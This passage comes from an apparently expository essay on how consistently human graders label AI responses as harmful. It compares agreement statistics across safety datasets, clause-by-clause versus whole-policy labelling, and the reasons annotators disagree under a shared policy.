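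A fifth group could use the full policy with its examples removed. Everyone would get the same pay and practice items, and the researchers would record how long people spent and how many dropped out. They would calculate uncertainty by resampling people as well as responses, since one unusually strict person can shift the average for a group of 20. Asking everyone to label some responses again a few weeks later would show whether the policy made individuals more consistent or only increased agreement between people.

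Researchers could also test a second policy of the same length and clarity under which some responses get the opposite label, such as one without the exception for emergency advice about painkillers. If both policies raised agreement equally, that would be strong evidence that graders agree because they share a rule, regardless of its content.

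## Agreement reported in harmlessness datasets for language models

Published datasets of AI responses may also show the effect of a written policy, because some of their annotators had almost no guidance and others had a great deal. However, many papers report too little to be useful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of trying to provoke a model into harmful output. Twenty-three papers gave no definition of harm, five developed their own, and only 13 used human annotation. Wan and colleagues also labelled 1,040 responses for their own experiment, but they could not measure agreement because one person did all the labelling.

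### Labels from overall impressions

For Anthropic's 2022 dataset, crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two responses without a definition of harm. Bai and colleagues compared the crowdworkers' choices with their own on about 320 examples and found about 63% agreement. Guessing would give 50%, so kappa is about 0.26.

The examples came from a test set that mixed harmlessness comparisons with helpfulness comparisons, so the figure covers both. It measures agreement between crowdworkers and researchers, not among crowdworkers, and the researchers suspected that they had drawn a poor sample. However, the dataset left out comparisons in which the crowdworker had expressed only the weakest preference, which should have removed many near-ties and made agreement easier.

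A preference model trained on the crowdworkers' choices agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Training on thousands of choices probably averaged out individual mistakes. Labels with poor agreement can therefore still produce a useful model, though averaging can't remove a mistake that most crowdworkers share.

A related Anthropic project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), measured agreement more directly. Crowdworkers had made nearly 39,000 attempts to provoke harmful responses from the company's models. The researchers sampled 500 attempts on each of two models. Three reviewers read each conversation and rated, on a five-point scale, how successfully the attacker had made the assistant "say something bad".

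Fleiss' kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale when the attacker's own rating counted as a fourth opinion. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also dropped the attacker's rating. They calculated all three figures from the same set of ratings, without any relabelling. On the five-point scale, even small differences counted as full disagreements. The attackers may have rated differently because they were judging their own work.

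Answering a question about "something bad" takes little more than an overall impression. But the reviewers could share examples and ask the research staff questions in a Slack group, so they may have developed a common, unwritten standard.

Some disagreements in this kind of data are about facts, and a clearer definition of harm wouldn't help resolve them. A few attackers asked how to make a bomb or methamphetamine, and the researchers weren't sure that crowdworkers knew enough to evaluate the answers. Wan and colleagues had the same problem even with a written criterion. An annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible.

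### A few categories, or a list of short rules

The 2024 audit of Anthropic's data also reports agreement, but for the auditors' labels, not the crowdworkers'. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the favoured responses into acceptable, unhelpful and harmful, with one label per response. They then labelled 400 responses again to check for disagreement, and Cohen's kappa was 0.50.

The totals for each category barely changed. One set of labels had 184 unhelpful and 162 harmful responses, and the other had 183 and 170. The auditors take this as a sign of reliability, but similar totals can hide a lot of mismatches. The published counts put chance agreement at about 0.40, so a kappa of 0.50 means that the labels matched on about 70% of responses and differed on roughly 120 of the 400. (One set of counts adds up to 413, so these figures are approximate.)

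In one disputed response, the chatbot said it wouldn't call itself a supporter of Black Lives Matter because it would prefer the movement to be less confrontational. One auditor labeled this harmful and another labeled it acceptable. In a second response, the chatbot explained "gayest" as a word for something stereotypically gay, then said it still didn't understand the question. One auditor labeled this harmful and another labeled it unhelpful, and arguably both were right. A written rule about which category takes priority would have settled the second dispute, but settling the first would have required a rule about political opinions.

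The Sparrow study by Glaese and colleagues comes closer to the missing experiment than InfoBench does, because people judged the same AI conversations against both a general rule and specific ones. The researchers collected 1,078 conversations in which participants tried to make a chatbot break a rule, and two raters judged each conversation against every rule, including the catch-all rule against harmful statements.

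Krippendorff's alpha was 0.37 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.46) for the catch-all rule and 0.53 (0.47 to 0.59) for whether the chatbot had broken any of the specific harm rules. Both figures come from the same conversations, so the gap can't be due to easier conversations.

Merging the specific rules into one verdict may explain part of this difference. If one rater marks a remark as an insult but not a stereotype, and the other does the reverse, they disagree about both rules but agree that the chatbot broke some rule. The merged figure reflects only that agreement. The share of conversations marked as violations may also have differed between the two questions, which would affect alpha. Because no rater judged more than five rules per conversation, a merged verdict isn't quite the same as the verdict one person would reach by reading a whole policy.

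Among the single rules, agreement on the catch-all rule fell in the middle of the range, and agreement on some specific rules was low. One of these prohibited microaggressions, described as statements that communicate bias "in subtle ways". That is narrower than "harmful", but a rater still has to decide what counts as subtle bias. The raters had already worked through five to ten practice tasks with explained answers, and the researchers kept data only from those who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks.

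### Harm categories and trained annotators

For *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), more than 70 crowdworkers checked answers against 14 harm categories, such as self-harm, privacy violation and animal abuse. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The crowdworkers agreed on 81.68% of the safe-or-unsafe labels. About 55% of labels were "unsafe", so chance agreement was about 51%. If the published rate counts matching pairs of labels, kappa was about 0.63.

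Many of the questions came from Anthropic's red-teaming attempts, so this 0.63 and the reviewers' 0.55 are more comparable than most pairs of figures from different datasets. But Ji and colleagues used only the opening question of each attempt and generated new answers, which averaged about 60 words in the first release, whereas Anthropic's reviewers judged whole conversations. Oesterling and colleagues count *BeaverTails* among the datasets without detailed guidelines, although its crowdworkers did have explanations of the categories.

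The same crowdworkers also ranked answers to each question by harmlessness, and agreed only 60.91% of the time. Even this figure is inflated, because they could see whether each answer was already labelled safe or unsafe, and the task required them to rank safe answers above unsafe ones. If a fifth of the comparisons paired a safe answer with an unsafe one, and everyone saw the same labels and followed the rule, agreement on the rest would be about 51%, barely above chance. Crowdworkers could use the categories to judge whether an answer was safe, but the categories gave little help in choosing between two safe answers or two unsafe ones.

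More careful preparation doesn't always produce higher agreement. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, built a dataset called AIMS from users' prompts, without any AI responses. Six university students labelled the prompts, writing a sentence about what the user wanted and then rating how harmful the prompt was. They had category definitions from an earlier safety dataset and calibrated on 30 shared prompts beforehand. On 225 prompts that more than one student labelled, kappa for the harmful-or-safe label was 0.55.

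The researchers deliberately chose hard prompts, keeping only those that a classifier they had trained gave a 35% to 65% chance of being harmful. One prompt asks for a comedy sketch about refugees, supposedly for a study of humour. Students could flag prompts that were too ambiguous to label. The researchers removed 11% of the annotations, mostly for this reason, so the agreement figure leaves out some of the most difficult cases. Still, with the same prompts and training method, the students' labels produced a slightly better classifier than the original dataset's labels did, with an average F1 of 0.811 instead of 0.800.

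Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GuardTrace-VL*, report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 among three experts with at least two years' experience in AI safety. Their dataset contains questions, often with images, together with a model's reasoning and answer. The experts labelled 50 samples separately, using short definitions of "safe", "potentially harmful" and "harmful", and then discussed their differences until they agreed.

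The 0.74 covers only samples with "conflicting initial votes (i.e., 1:1:1)". Elsewhere in the paper, 1:1:1 means that three AI models each gave the sample a different label. If it means the same here, the experts agreed well on samples that had split the models, though these samples may not have been hard for people. But the quoted phrase comes after a description of the experts' own labelling, so it could mean that the experts split three ways. In that case, none of their first labels on these samples would have matched, and they could have reached 0.74 only by relabelling the samples after discussion.

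This more likely refers to the AI models, given the rest of the paper. Either way, the figure is weak evidence about the dataset as a whole, because the models split three ways on only 287 of the 9,862 training samples, and their votes decided the labels of the others.

The highest figure comes from *Code Red!* (2025), which tested how models respond to harmful programming requests. Three authors discussed the labels, extended the definitions and chose examples. They then separately labelled 1,000 responses on a four-level scale and reached an alpha of 0.95. Many of the remaining disagreements arose because someone missed a brief warning in a long response and labelled the response as a plain answer. It is much easier to agree on whether a response contains a warning than on whether it could hurt someone.

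### Why the figures can't be ranked

The table lists these results roughly in order of how much written guidance the graders had. The kappas marked "about" are the estimates worked out above.

| Source | Question | Guidance | Items | Graders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Which response is more harmful, or more helpful? | Own intuitions | About 320 comparisons | Crowdworkers against researchers | 63% raw; kappa about 0.26 |
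| *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022 | Did the attacker make the assistant say something bad? | General instructions | 1,000 randomly chosen attempts | 3 reviewers each | Fleiss' kappa 0.55 |
| Glaese and colleagues, 2022 | Did the chatbot break the catch-all harm rule? | One sentence | 1,078 attempts to provoke violations | 2 raters each | Alpha 0.37 |
| Chehbouni and colleagues, 2024 | Acceptable, unhelpful or harmful? | Three categories | 400 favoured responses | Authors, 2 labels each | Cohen's kappa 0.50 |
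| Glaese and colleagues, 2022 | Did it break any specific harm rule? | A list of short rules | The same 1,078 | 2 raters per rule | Alpha 0.53 |
| Ji and colleagues, 2023 | Safe or unsafe? | 14 explained categories | Answers to provocative questions | Crowdworkers, 3.3 labels each on average | 82% raw; kappa about 0.63 |
| Ferrao and colleagues, 2026 | Is the prompt harmful? | Category definitions and a calibration round | 225 borderline prompts | 6 students in all | Cohen's kappa 0.55 |
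| Xiang and colleagues, 2025 | Safe, potentially harmful or harmful? | Three definitions and discussion of 50 samples | Samples with three-way splits | 3 experts | Fleiss' kappa 0.74 |
| *Code Red!*, 2025 | Which of four levels of harmfulness? | Extended definitions, examples and discussion | 1,000 responses to coding requests | 3 authors | Alpha 0.95 |

Agreement tends to rise down the table, but the policies may not be the reason. Reviewers who asked whether an assistant had said something bad and students who had definitions and a calibration round both scored 0.55. The definitions may still have helped, because the students got only prompts that a classifier couldn't label confidently, while the reviewers' random sample presumably included plenty of obvious successes and failures. If the two groups had swapped items, the reviewers' kappa would probably have fallen.

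The items alone can change agreement a great deal. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of responses from four AI models on the same five-point scale. Alpha was 0.818 for GPT-4o's responses and 0.534 for Claude Sonnet 3.5's. This gap of 0.28 is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring rows in the table, although only the model being judged changed. Harmful responses may have been rarer among Claude's, which would lower alpha. The most common disagreement in the whole set was between a standard refusal and a response that was "not at all harmful", a distinction that hardly matters for safety.

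The graders' training varies along with the guidance. The two highest figures both come from groups of three specialists or authors who had discussed examples beforehand. The graders in *Code Red!* had also extended the definitions themselves, so they knew what they meant by each label even where the written definition was incomplete. Crowdworkers with the same document might agree much less. The discussions may also have raised both figures by making the graders' judgments less independent.

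Annotators who get help from AI can also agree without having reached a label separately, because they may accept the same suggestion from a model. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) has some of the most detailed guidance of any harmlessness dataset, with 19 harm categories and three severity levels. Minor harm, for instance, is short-term and people can recover from it without outside help. According to *CourtGuard*, people produced the labels together with GPT-4, which was added partly because even trained annotators were inconsistent.

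### What the figures still support

People share some sense of what harm is even with little written guidance. Anthropic's reviewers agreed well above chance about what counted as "something bad", so a policy for AI responses can build on existing agreement. Graders can also agree very closely on AI responses, at least when the labels describe visible features and the graders helped to define them. But none of the crowdworker figures in the table reaches 0.8, even with 14 harm categories.

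Sparrow's comparison is the best evidence here for the effect of the rules themselves, because it kept the conversations fixed. Alpha was 0.16 higher with specific rules, though merging them may account for some of the difference. The gain was much larger in Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment, but its guidelines were much more detailed than Sparrow's specific rules, which were only a sentence or two each.

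## Answering clause by clause versus judging the whole rule

Sparrow's raters judged its specific rules separately, and the researchers combined the answers afterwards. The researchers could instead have shown raters the whole list and asked for one verdict. Any team with a written policy faces the same choice, which can change the labels even when the policy stays the same.

In clause-by-clause labelling, graders answer a separate question about each clause of the policy, and a fixed formula combines the answers into a verdict. In whole-rule labelling, graders read the full policy and decide themselves whether the response violates it.

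For the painkiller response, a clause-by-clause form would ask three questions:

1. Does the response state an amount or a method that people could use to injure themselves? *Yes.*
2. Does it tell a particular person what dose to take without sending that person to a doctor or pharmacist? *No.*
3. Is it general safety information about a medicine that also explains how to get emergency help? *Yes.*

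The formula is:

harmful = (yes to 1 and no to 3) or yes to 2

The formula gives "harmless". A grader who reads the whole policy and applies it correctly reaches the same verdict, because the formula only restates the policy.

The two methods can give different verdicts when a grader is unsure. On the form, a grader who leans towards thinking the toxic dose is too specific to be "general" answers no to question 3, which makes the verdict "harmful". If they had read the whole policy and given one verdict, they might have decided that its writer can't have meant to ban an answer that tells people to go to hospital. But the form helps a hurried grader who would otherwise stop at clause 1, because it makes them answer a question about the exception.

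### An experiment with four simple rules

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether verdicts built from separate answers match the verdicts people give directly. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a code for dogs in an apartment building and guidelines for comments on an online forum. Each rule listed three features, any one of which was a violation. A dog broke the apartment code if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking. A comment broke the forum guidelines if it was threatening, used obscene language, or was negative about something like race or religion.

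The researchers gathered 2,000 images or comments for each rule and paid crowdworkers to label them. The feature group never saw the rule and only said whether each of the three features was present. The researchers counted a violation if a person said yes to any of them. The rule group read the rule, said whether the item violated it, and then justified the verdict by marking which features were present. Twenty people from each group labelled each item, giving 40,000 verdicts per group for each rule.

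The feature group's answers produced more violations under all four rules, although logically both groups should have found the same number. The average share of people finding a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in that group for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The average gap per item, ignoring its direction, was about 20 points for meals and dogs and about 10 for clothing and comments.

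Part of the gap on each item is due to chance. If exactly half of all crowdworkers would call a particular dog a violation, two random groups of 20 would still differ by about 13 percentage points on average. Differences that run in the same direction across items are better evidence, because chance would raise the violation rate on some items and lower it on others.

The researchers also tested each item separately. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 37.8% of meals, the highest share among the four kinds of item, and on 3.5% of comments, the lowest. With the 5% cutoff they used, a test could flag up to about 5% of items even if the groups judged identically, so the result for comments doesn't show that the groups judged any particular comment differently. With only 20 people per group, the test could also have missed many moderate differences. Comments are the kind of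 item most like AI responses, so the effect on harmlessness labels may be fairly small.

Disputed items differed more often, with the figure rising to 63% among meals on which at least 20% of the feature group's verdicts disagreed. The researchers had chosen items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so a random sample would probably show fewer differences.

### Context, question order and trained models

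The rule group may have judged differently because it had more context. An outfit might show a lot of skin for an office but not for a night out. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues asked another group the feature questions with a hint about the setting, such as whether a dog would be out of place in a small indoor space. Verdicts built from this group's answers still differed from the rule group's on average. For meals and dogs, the hint made no significant difference to the feature answers. For comments, it raised the share of items that differed significantly from the rule group's verdicts to about 10%.

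The main result also held up in other checks. Whether the researchers asked if an item violated the rule or complied with it made no significant difference. They had recruited the groups through successive batches of tasks, so the groups could have included different kinds of people, but the gap remained after they adjusted for demographic differences.

The check on question order matters most for policy-based labelling. People who knew the rule gave similar verdicts whether they judged the violation before or after the features. So the feature group may have been stricter because its members didn't know they were judging a violation, rather than because they answered separate questions. The rule group also marked 11 of the 12 features less often than the feature group did, which fits this explanation.

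Graders who apply a safety policy clause by clause usually know how their answers will be used. The experiment had no group that read the rule but answered only the feature questions, with a formula used to calculate the verdict. Such a group might have been nearly as lenient as the rule group.

The difference also affected models trained on the labels. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each group's labels, then tested how well they predicted the rule group's verdicts on new items. Classifiers trained on the feature group's labels were less accurate and reported more false violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20% to 40% label noise or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, switching to the rule group's labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model.

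These comparisons treat the rule group's verdicts as correct. A developer who trusted the feature group more would test the classifiers on that group's labels instead, and might well get the opposite result.

Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently from Röttger and colleagues. They use it for the feature answers and call the direct verdicts "normative", while Röttger and colleagues use it for labelling that collects personal views. Balagopalan and colleagues class both of Röttger's approaches as descriptive because, in their view, graders in both judge whether a text has some property, such as being hateful, and don't directly judge whether it broke a rule. The distinction is narrow, since judging whether a post meets detailed criteria for hate speech is close to judging whether it breaks a rule.

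### How small mistakes add up

Combining clauses can also produce extra violations through arithmetic alone. Suppose a policy has k clauses, any one of which is enough for a violation, and a grader wrongly answers yes to each with probability p. A harmless response gets the right verdict only if the grader avoids a mistake on every clause. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of a wrong "harmful" verdict is:

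1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 5%, that is about 14% for 3 clauses and 64% for 20. The table also shows how often two such graders would agree about the harmless response if each grader's mistakes were also independent of the other's.

| Clauses | One grader wrongly says "harmful" | Two graders agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 75.5% |
| 14 | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 64.2% | 54.0% |
| 60 | 95.4% | 91.2% |

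As the policy gets longer, agreement between the two graders falls and then recovers. With 60 clauses, they agree 91% of the time because both nearly always call the harmless response harmful. To keep wrong verdicts at 5% under a 20-clause policy, a grader could get only about one in 400 clause judgments wrong.

Real graders do better than the table suggests. If the *BeaverTails* crowdworkers had made independent mistakes at a 5% rate on each of the 14 categories, they would have agreed on only half of the safe answers. Even with perfect agreement on the unsafe ones, they would have agreed on at most about 78% of answers overall. They actually agreed on 82%.

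One reason is that most clauses are irrelevant to any given response. Hardly anyone would flag the painkiller answer for animal abuse, so only the number of clauses that a response comes close to violating matters.

Mistakes also tend to occur together. A grader who dislikes a response may wrongly say yes to several clauses, which produces only one wrong verdict. The rate of wrong verdicts would stay at 5% for any number of clauses if a grader's mistakes always fell on the same responses, and would rise to p × k, or 15% for three clauses, if they never did. The way the form presents the questions may affect how often mistakes occur together. When Huynh and colleagues put all the yes-or-no questions in one prompt, their model graders leaned heavily towards "yes".

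Combining the answers can't explain the whole gap in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, because the feature group said yes more often to nearly every individual feature.

The formula also assumes that one clause is enough for a violation. If a violation requires several conditions at once, missed violations add up instead. A grader who independently overlooks each of two required conditions 10% of the time will catch only 81% of violations. Graders can also make mistakes about exceptions. The painkiller response gets the right verdict only if the grader answers correctly about both the exception and clause 2. With a 5% chance of a mistake on each, about 10% of verdicts would be wrong.

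### Two cases where separate questions raised agreement

If mistakes add up, separate questions could lower agreement. In two projects they raised it, though neither project involved harmful AI responses.

*InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) used three experts' judgments to determine which of two models had followed each instruction better, or whether they had tied. The experts' kappa was 0.28 when these comparisons were based on overall scores and 0.53 when they were based on answers to separate yes-or-no questions. The comparison covered only 50 instructions. The experts also always gave the overall scores first, so they already knew each output when they answered the separate questions, which may have raised their agreement on those questions.

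Qin and colleagues also combined the answers by calculating the percentage that were yes. With six questions, one wrong answer changes that score by a sixth, whereas one mistaken yes under a harm policy can reverse the verdict. How the answers are combined may therefore matter as much as whether the question is split.

The other project is closer to content moderation. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, gave people without legal training the text of Germany's law on incitement to hatred and asked them which of 156 posts were punishable. They agreed very little with one another. Other people answered a series of simpler questions drawn from the law, about whether the post refers to a group or to a person as a member of one, whether the group is defined by something like race or religion, and whether the post incites hatred or violence against it.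 A post counted as punishable only if it met every condition.

The people who answered the separate questions agreed more with each other and with public prosecutors who had judged the same posts. The prosecutors agreed well with each other without using the questions, so legal training seems to have had the same effect. Volunteers had made up the posts, because German prosecutors would have had to open an investigation into any real post that was punishable.

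This doesn't contradict Balagopalan and colleagues. A rule against large dogs is easy to remember as a whole, but a criminal statute contains terms that most people have never had to define. Zufall and colleagues also used German court decisions to define "inciting" and "hatred". If the people who answered separate questions were also given these definitions, some of their higher agreement may have come from the definitions.

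### Agreeing on the verdict for different reasons

Graders can agree on every verdict and still disagree about the policy. Here are four invented responses labelled under the painkiller policy:

| Response | Grader A says it violates | Grader B says it violates | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a user with a headache to take double the dose on the packet | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Both harmful |
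| Tells a user to take a friend's leftover sleeping pills | Clause 2 | Clause 1 | Both harmful |
| Explains how to store medicines | Neither | Neither | Both harmless |
| Explains what a pharmacist does | Neither | Neither | Both harmless |

The graders agree on all four verdicts, so kappa is 1. On clause 1, they agree on only two of the four responses. Each grader flagged one response under that clause, so chance agreement is 0.625 and kappa is −0.33. The figures for clause 2 are the same.

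If the company deleted clause 2 and recalculated the verdicts from the old answers, the hidden disagreement would show up in the verdicts. Grader A's answers would make only the headache response harmful, and grader B's only the one about sleeping pills, so agreement on verdicts would fall from 100% to 50%. A developer who had seen only the original kappa could not have predicted this drop.

Agreement on the clauses can also be higher than agreement on the verdict. Zufall and colleagues later had two people without legal training label a larger set of posts, this time under the EU rules that the German law implements. Kappa was 0.53 for whether a post mentioned a protected group and 0.56 for whether it incited hatred or violence, but only 0.33 for whether it was punishable. The researchers conclude that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation.

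That can't be quite right, because the verdict followed automatically from the answers about group and conduct. The low kappa must come from those answers, and one of them already required a lot of interpretation. Kappa was 0.11 for "inciting hatred" alone. Kappa also depends on how common a label is, and only 4% of posts in the final dataset were punishable, while about 12% incited hatred or violence. If the two people used the labels about that often, they agreed on roughly 95% of verdicts and 90% of answers about conduct, so their raw agreement was higher for the verdict even though kappa was lower.

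A report should therefore give agreement on both the verdict and the clauses. *A Decomposition-Based Approach for Evaluating and Analyzing Inter-Annotator Disagreement* (2022), which studies labels that mark elements of a story, splits each annotation into two levels and reports kappa on the second level only where annotators agreed on the first. For a harm policy, the first level could be the verdict, and the second could be the clauses cited for responses that both graders called harmful. In the table above, both graders called two responses harmful but did not cite the same clause for either.

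Graders can agree much more on some real clauses than on others. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026), five people with a research background in language technology judged 200 texts under three separate criteria. Pairs of annotators agreed 70% of the time on offensive wording, 71% on harmful intent and 83% on usable instructions for causing harm. If disagreements on the three criteria were unrelated, two annotators would agree on all three for only about 41% of texts. Agreement on ordinary texts would probably be higher, because the texts were chosen to include many on which the criteria conflict, and annotators could also answer "uncertain".

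One text in the wider project was a question about how to kill a person and get away with it. It violates the criterion on intent but not the one on instructions, because it contains no instructions. A single "unsafe" label would hide that difference. Zhang and colleagues found that four AI models each matched at least 90% of the merged labels on a set of chatbot conversations. But when the criteria on intent and instructions called for different labels, no model got both right more than 17% of the time.

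### Lenient verdicts or answers that others can check

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation. People may need more convincing to say that a rule was broken than to say that a dog is large, because wrongly finding a violation might cause the owner to lose a home. The researchers don't treat this as an error. Juries usually announce a verdict without first reporting their findings of fact, and US Supreme Court justices vote before one of them writes out the reasons.

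This would explain why the rule group was more lenient under all four rules, but the experiment didn't measure how bad people thought each kind of mistake would be. It's also unclear what would happen with AI responses, where it isn't obvious who should get the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly calling the painkiller answer harmful could keep safety information from a worried parent, but calling a dangerous answer harmless could get someone hurt. A grader who worries more about the second mistake might be stricter when judging the whole policy than when answering about single clauses.

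The main argument for answering clause by clause is that other people can check the answers. If a grader only labels the painkiller response harmless, a reviewer can't tell whether the grader applied the exception or missed the toxic dose. With separate answers, the reviewer can find a mistake and correct it without redoing the rest. The answers can also be reused. Zufall and colleagues point out that labels for groups and conduct could be used under another country's law if someone changed the list of protected groups. For example, German law can protect refugees, while the EU's minimum standard doesn't cover them as a general category.

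Answering each clause separately still takes judgment. Someone has to decide how large a "large" dog is, or how general "general" information must be. Balagopalan and colleagues warn that splitting a rule into factual questions may create "a false promise of objectivity". If people answer those questions more strictly when they can't see the rule, answers they gave for one purpose may not be safe to reuse for another.

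For a safety policy, it seems best to show graders the whole policy and collect an overall verdict as well as an answer for each clause. The team can then compare each grader's verdict with the one the formula gives from the clause answers. Some conflicts won't show up, because people may adjust their clause answers to fit a verdict they have already reached, as earlier psychology experiments found with judgments about legal cases. The conflicts that do appear can show the policy's writer where the rule bans something graders think it should allow. For example, if the painkiller policy had no exception, some graders would probably answer yes to clause 1 and still call the response harmless.

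## Why people still disagree when they share a policy

Annotators who have read the same policy can still label the same response differently. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes: annotators may misunderstand the task, the policy's wording may allow several readings, or annotators may hold different values.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all label the painkiller answer "harmful", although it is harmless under the invented policy. Ana thinks the user sounds suicidal and labels the whole exchange, although her task was to label only the response. Ben reads the exception but decides that an exact toxic dose isn't "general" safety information. Chloe understands the exception but ignores it because she believes a chatbot should never state a toxic dose.

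Ana needs clearer instructions and perhaps some practice items. The policy's writer should revisit the word "general" in light of Ben's label. Neither remedy would change Chloe's mind. The company can tell her to apply the policy anyway, or it can discuss whether the exception should exist and who should help decide. Most projects instead take a majority vote, which treats all three labels alike. Oesterling and colleagues warn that this often leaves the ambiguity unresolved and may silence minority views.

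The item itself can also cause disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, groups the sources into data, task and annotators, and notes that they interact. It counts ambiguous or poor-quality text as a data problem. The painkiller question has this kind of problem because it doesn't show who is asking. A policy can specify what graders should assume about the person, but they still won't know who it is.

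### When clarifying a word means choosing a value

Oesterling and colleagues admit that ambiguity and differing values are often hard to separate. Their example is an instruction to encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but any definition of equality precise enough to settle a hard case would favour some people's idea of it over others'.

An experiment with psychiatrists shows the same problem in actual ratings. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 responses from four AI models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used eight five-point scales, with a written description of every point. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scales together, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

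The graders still agreed poorly. Their intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the scales. By a common convention, anything below 0.40 is poor.

The lowest figure was for "boundaries", which covers how clearly a response explains the AI's limits and advises professional help when needed. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

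In interviews afterwards, C reported giving high marks only when a response explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that A and C hold different values about the role of AI in mental health, and doubt that more calibration would help.

The scale's wording must have contributed too. A score of 4 required a "clear role statement" and a recommendation of professional care when warranted. A score of 2 meant that the response had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans. A response that refers the user to a doctor and diagnoses nothing, but never mentions being an AI, fits neither description, so A could reasonably round up and C round down.

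Adding a sentence to the policy to say whether a referral counts as a role statement might have removed most of the difference between the scores. But whoever wrote it would have had to decide whether a chatbot must remind distressed people that it is a machine, which is what A and C disagree about. Averaging 2 and 4 doesn't avoid that choice either, because a 3 describes a response with a partial disclaimer that is still a little too directive, and neither psychiatrist saw the response that way.

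The evidence about the psychiatrists' views on harm is weaker. The scores don't support the paper's claim that C consistently saw more danger. The paper bases this on C having the highest average scores for severity of harm (4.73) and likelihood of harm (4.78), but 5 on the published scales means no foreseeable harm. Either C followed the scales and thought that nearly all the responses were safe, or C reversed them and some of the disagreement came from misunderstanding the task.

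Raters also disagreed partly because they lacked information about the patient. Psychiatrist B pointed out that a response could suit one patient and harm another, so a rater has to picture who is receiving it: "I might imagine a different person than you do."

### Inferring an annotator's rules from the labels

To choose the right remedy, a developer has to find out why people disagreed, and one way is to ask them. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic reasoning in online comments, annotators reviewed their disagreements and sorted them into compatible answers, subjective differences and errors. Their original answers matched exactly on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question.

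Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. Usually one annotator had interpreted the comment differently but accepted that the other interpretation was valid. These are the annotators' own explanations, though, and they may find it easier to call a label subjective than to admit a mistake.

Oesterling and colleagues avoid asking, partly because explanations cost time and partly because psychologists have found that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Instead, they infer each person's working policy from the labels alone. They call the result an annotator policy model, and build it in four steps:

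1. An AI model lists the words and phrases in a dataset that bear on safety. The researchers remove near-duplicates and group the rest into concepts. For *BeaverTails* this gave 483 concepts, such as "weaponry" and "drug acquisition".
2. Software marks which concepts appear in each text, about ten on average. The marks record only what a text mentions, and leave open whether the mention is harmful.
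3. For each annotator, an algorithm finds a short list of rules that predicts that person's labels. One rule might be "unsafe if the text mentions explosives", and another "unsafe if it mentions both substances and ways of taking drugs". Every text counts as safe until a rule applies.
4. The researchers compare the lists and look for rules that one annotator has and another lacks.

Another version of the model gives each concept a weight of zero or more and adds up the weights. In both versions, a concept can make a text look less safe but never safer. The researchers chose this to avoid silly rules such as "safe if it mentions food".

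In a test of the method, GPT-4o played two annotators, one instructed to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe. The concepts used only by the first annotator's model were all about drugs, and those used only by the second's were all about weapons, so the method recovered the known difference.

Real differences are likely to be subtler. The models predicted 71% to 83% of the labels that five AI annotators gave to new texts, and got the other 17% to 29% wrong. Pairs of these annotators disagreed on only 10% to 20% of the *BeaverTails* texts. When two annotators differ that little, a difference between their inferred rules could easily be a fitting error, so someone should check it against the texts.

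### What the rules showed about human annotators

Oesterling and colleagues then applied the method to DICES, a dataset of 43,050 ratings in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations between users and a chatbot. The users had tried to provoke the chatbot, and the annotators judged whether its response was safe. For this dataset, the researchers added concepts that describe conduct, such as the chatbot asking a follow-up question. They also fitted a model to safety experts' labels and looked for rules that individual annotators had but the experts' model lacked.

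Some annotators labelled conversations unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the chatbot had responded safely. Oesterling and colleagues say these annotators misunderstood the task, as Ana did. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. Still others objected to follow-up questions about a harmful topic, which could invite the user to say more.

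The researchers blame ambiguity for the objections to deflection and follow-up questions, because the policy didn't clearly cover either. A clearer policy might settle how to label these responses, but the objections could also come from values. Someone who thinks letting a racist remark pass is harmful would object to deflection however the policy was worded. Ana's apparent misunderstanding may also reflect her values, since someone who believes a chatbot should refuse to talk to hateful users at all would produce much the same labels. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows what annotators disagree about but not why.

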